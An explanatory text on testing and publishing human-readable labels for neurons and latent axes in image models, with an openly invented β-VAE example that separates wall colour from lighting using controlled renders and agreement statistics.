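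Testing a label on a mix of top images and random ones can still fail to show that the label is too broad. Correlation detected the added images for 99.9% of neurons when the researchers used all the data, but for only 60% when they used 25 top images and 25 random ones. For example, if a feature is active for one image in 1,000 and an overly broad label also covers another image in 1,000, a random sample of 25 has only about a 2.5% chance of including one of the extra images. Chiaburu and colleagues test their automatic labels on five top images and five random ones, so their score may also be too high for overly broad labels.

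The most useful rival labels are a broader word, a narrower word, and a word for whatever usually appears with the property. The less common answers from the naming study are also good candidates. Heatmaps often can't show which label is right. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a red sports car, where the highlighted pixels fit "car", "red" and "sporty" equally well.

A researcher can distinguish between rival labels by using images in which only one property changes, such as the edited pairs that Klotz and colleagues used. Images generated from the label are not enough. A neuron that responds to pets in general will respond to every generated image of a dog, so the researcher also needs images of cats to test whether the label "dog" is too narrow.

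### An invented example

In this invented example, a researcher trains a β-VAE with ten coordinates on rendered pictures of a grey cube in a room. Most pictures with an orange wall also have a reddish lamp. As coordinate 4 changes, the wall turns from yellow to orange, and the cube and floor turn slightly red.

The researcher writes down the label "background colour" and sets a minimum agreement of 0.5. Twenty people who have not seen the label then look at traversals from eight starting images and describe what changes. Fourteen write "background colour", four write "lighting" and two write "mood".

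The 20 people form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The first group contains 91 pairs that agree, the second six and the third one, so 98 of the 190 pairs agree, a proportion of 0.52. Two people chosen at random would therefore use the same word only about half the time, although 70% gave the most common answer. With only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval for that 70% runs from about 48% to 85%.

The axis passes the agreement limit, but the vote doesn't show which description is correct, because everyone saw the same pictures, in which the wall colour and the apparent lighting changed together. Even if all 20 people had written "background colour", the researcher would still need pictures in which one changes without the other. The word "mood" is harder to test, because it may describe the effect of the colours on the viewer.

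To separate wall hue from lighting, the researcher uses the fact that a surface's colour in a picture depends on both its paint and the light. In a simple renderer without shadows or reflected light, one multiplies the two for each of the red, green and blue channels. This makes it possible to create the same wall pixels in different ways:

| Picture | Wall paint | Light | Wall in the picture | Grey cube in the picture |
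|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yellow (0.5, 0.5, 0) | white (1, 1, 1) | yellow (0.5, 0.5, 0) | grey |
| B | orange (0.5, 0.25, 0) | white (1, 1, 1) | orange (0.5, 0.25, 0) | grey |
| C | yellow (0.5, 0.5, 0) | reddish (1, 0.5, 0.5) | orange (0.5, 0.25, 0) | reddish |
| D | yellow-green (0.5, 1, 0) | reddish (1, 0.5, 0.5) | yellow (0.5, 0.5, 0) | reddish |

The wall has exactly the same pixels in B and C, but it is painted orange in B and yellow in C. The researcher runs the encoder on all four pictures and compares the values on axis 4 with the value for A. One unit is the expected response to a full change from yellow to orange, or from white to reddish light. Each possible outcome supports a different label:

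| A | B | C | D | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | "colour of the wall's paint" |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | "colour of the wall in the picture" |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | "colour of the light" |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | "overall tint of the picture", or no label |

The −1 appears because yellow-green and orange are equally far from yellow on the hue circle, in opposite directions. In the last row, the wall accounts for 60% of the response and the rest of the room for 40%.

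Before the test, the researcher decides that the label "colour of the wall in the picture" requires the axis's value to change by at least 0.8 when the wall's pixels change and by at most 0.1 when the rest of the room changes. Over 200 scenes, the value averages 0 when the wall looks yellow under white light, 0.1 when it looks yellow under reddish light, and 0.9 when it looks orange under either light. Changing only the wall's pixels therefore raises the value by 0.9 under white light and 0.8 under reddish light, an average of 0.85. Changing only the rest of the room raises it by 0.1 when the wall looks yellow and by 0 when it looks orange, an average of 0.05, so the axis meets both requirements. Repainting the floor also has almost no effect, so "wall" is more accurate than "background".

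This result concerns the encoder. The decoder still turns the cube slightly red when someone raises axis 4, so the four people who wrote "lighting" had noticed a real change. The label works for reading the wall's colour from a picture, but anyone who edits with the axis needs a warning that the cube changes too.

The researcher then repeats the traversal from 100 random starting images. The wall shifts towards orange in 97 of them, and the three failures all begin with a purple wall. When the researcher tries smaller and larger steps, the colour changes steadily between −1 and 1.5 but hardly at all outside that range. Of ten training runs with different seeds, seven contain an axis that gives the same pattern for pictures A to D, two contain one that follows the light, and one contains neither. This training method therefore often produces a wall-colour axis, but not always.

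Finally, the researcher tests a classifier that uses the code to tell bedrooms from kitchens. Changing axis 4 does not affect the classifier's output, so there is no evidence that the classifier uses this axis. The researcher then publishes this entry: "Axis 4: colour of the wall in the picture, tested from yellow-green to orange. Changing the axis also tints the cube. Found in 7 of 10 runs; no effect on the room classifier."

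The researcher also lists the other nine axes. Four passed their tests and have labels, two are unused, and three change the image in ways that different people described differently. Leaving out those three would make the model seem easier to understand than it is. Readers also need the total number of axes to judge how many labels may have passed by luck. If a test passes 5% of wrong labels and a researcher tries wrong labels on 1,000 SAE features, about 50 will pass.

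### When no single word fits

A researcher can also publish an axis without a one-word label. The main alternatives are a strip of images, a description with a stated range, and a neutral identifier such as "axis 7".

An image strip suits an axis that people recognise but cannot name. It avoids the risk of a misleading word, but readers may notice different things in it, and its most extreme images may not be typical. Leavitt and Morcos retell Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise, which look like television static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square. A good strip therefore includes several randomly chosen starting images, and values from the middle of the range as well as the ends.

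A description works better when the researcher knows what the axis does but no common word has the right scope. "Colour of the wall in the picture, from yellow-green to orange" is much longer than "background colour", but it prevents several wrong predictions. In an automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues, single-concept labels for neurons in one network had an average correlation of 0.18 with the neurons' activations. When the same method could combine concepts, as in "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", the average rose to 0.29, with about four concepts per label. They note that the combined labels are harder to understand and take more resources to test.

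Detailed descriptions may also help people make predictions. In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, most participants could name the two features, but predicting their activations was harder. Six of the 20 test images did not activate the feature at all. The seven of 16 participants who recognised all or nearly all of these had written more detailed descriptions than the others. This is weak evidence, because the comparison is small and more careful participants might both write more and predict better.

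A neutral identifier is best when people see a change but do not agree on what it is, or when a label has failed its tests. The identifier should not suggest a meaning. Even a vague name such as "warmth" would make some readers think of colour and others of temperature or friendliness.

Identifiers and strips are inconvenient for readers, who have to look up "axis 7" each time and cannot search for it by topic. With thousands of features, reading becomes impractical, and people will probably invent their own names. Descriptive labels also make errors easier to find, because researchers can test a description such as "colour of the light" but not an identifier. This is a good reason to use provisional labels during research, provided that researchers mark them as untested.

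In published results, a misleading word is usually a greater risk than an uninformative identifier. If an axis that follows the wall's colour is labelled "lighting", readers have no reason to check it, whereas readers who don't understand "axis 7" know to look at the pictures. A short description with an identifier and a link to the image strip reduces both problems. A single word can replace the description once it has passed the tests for how readers will use it.
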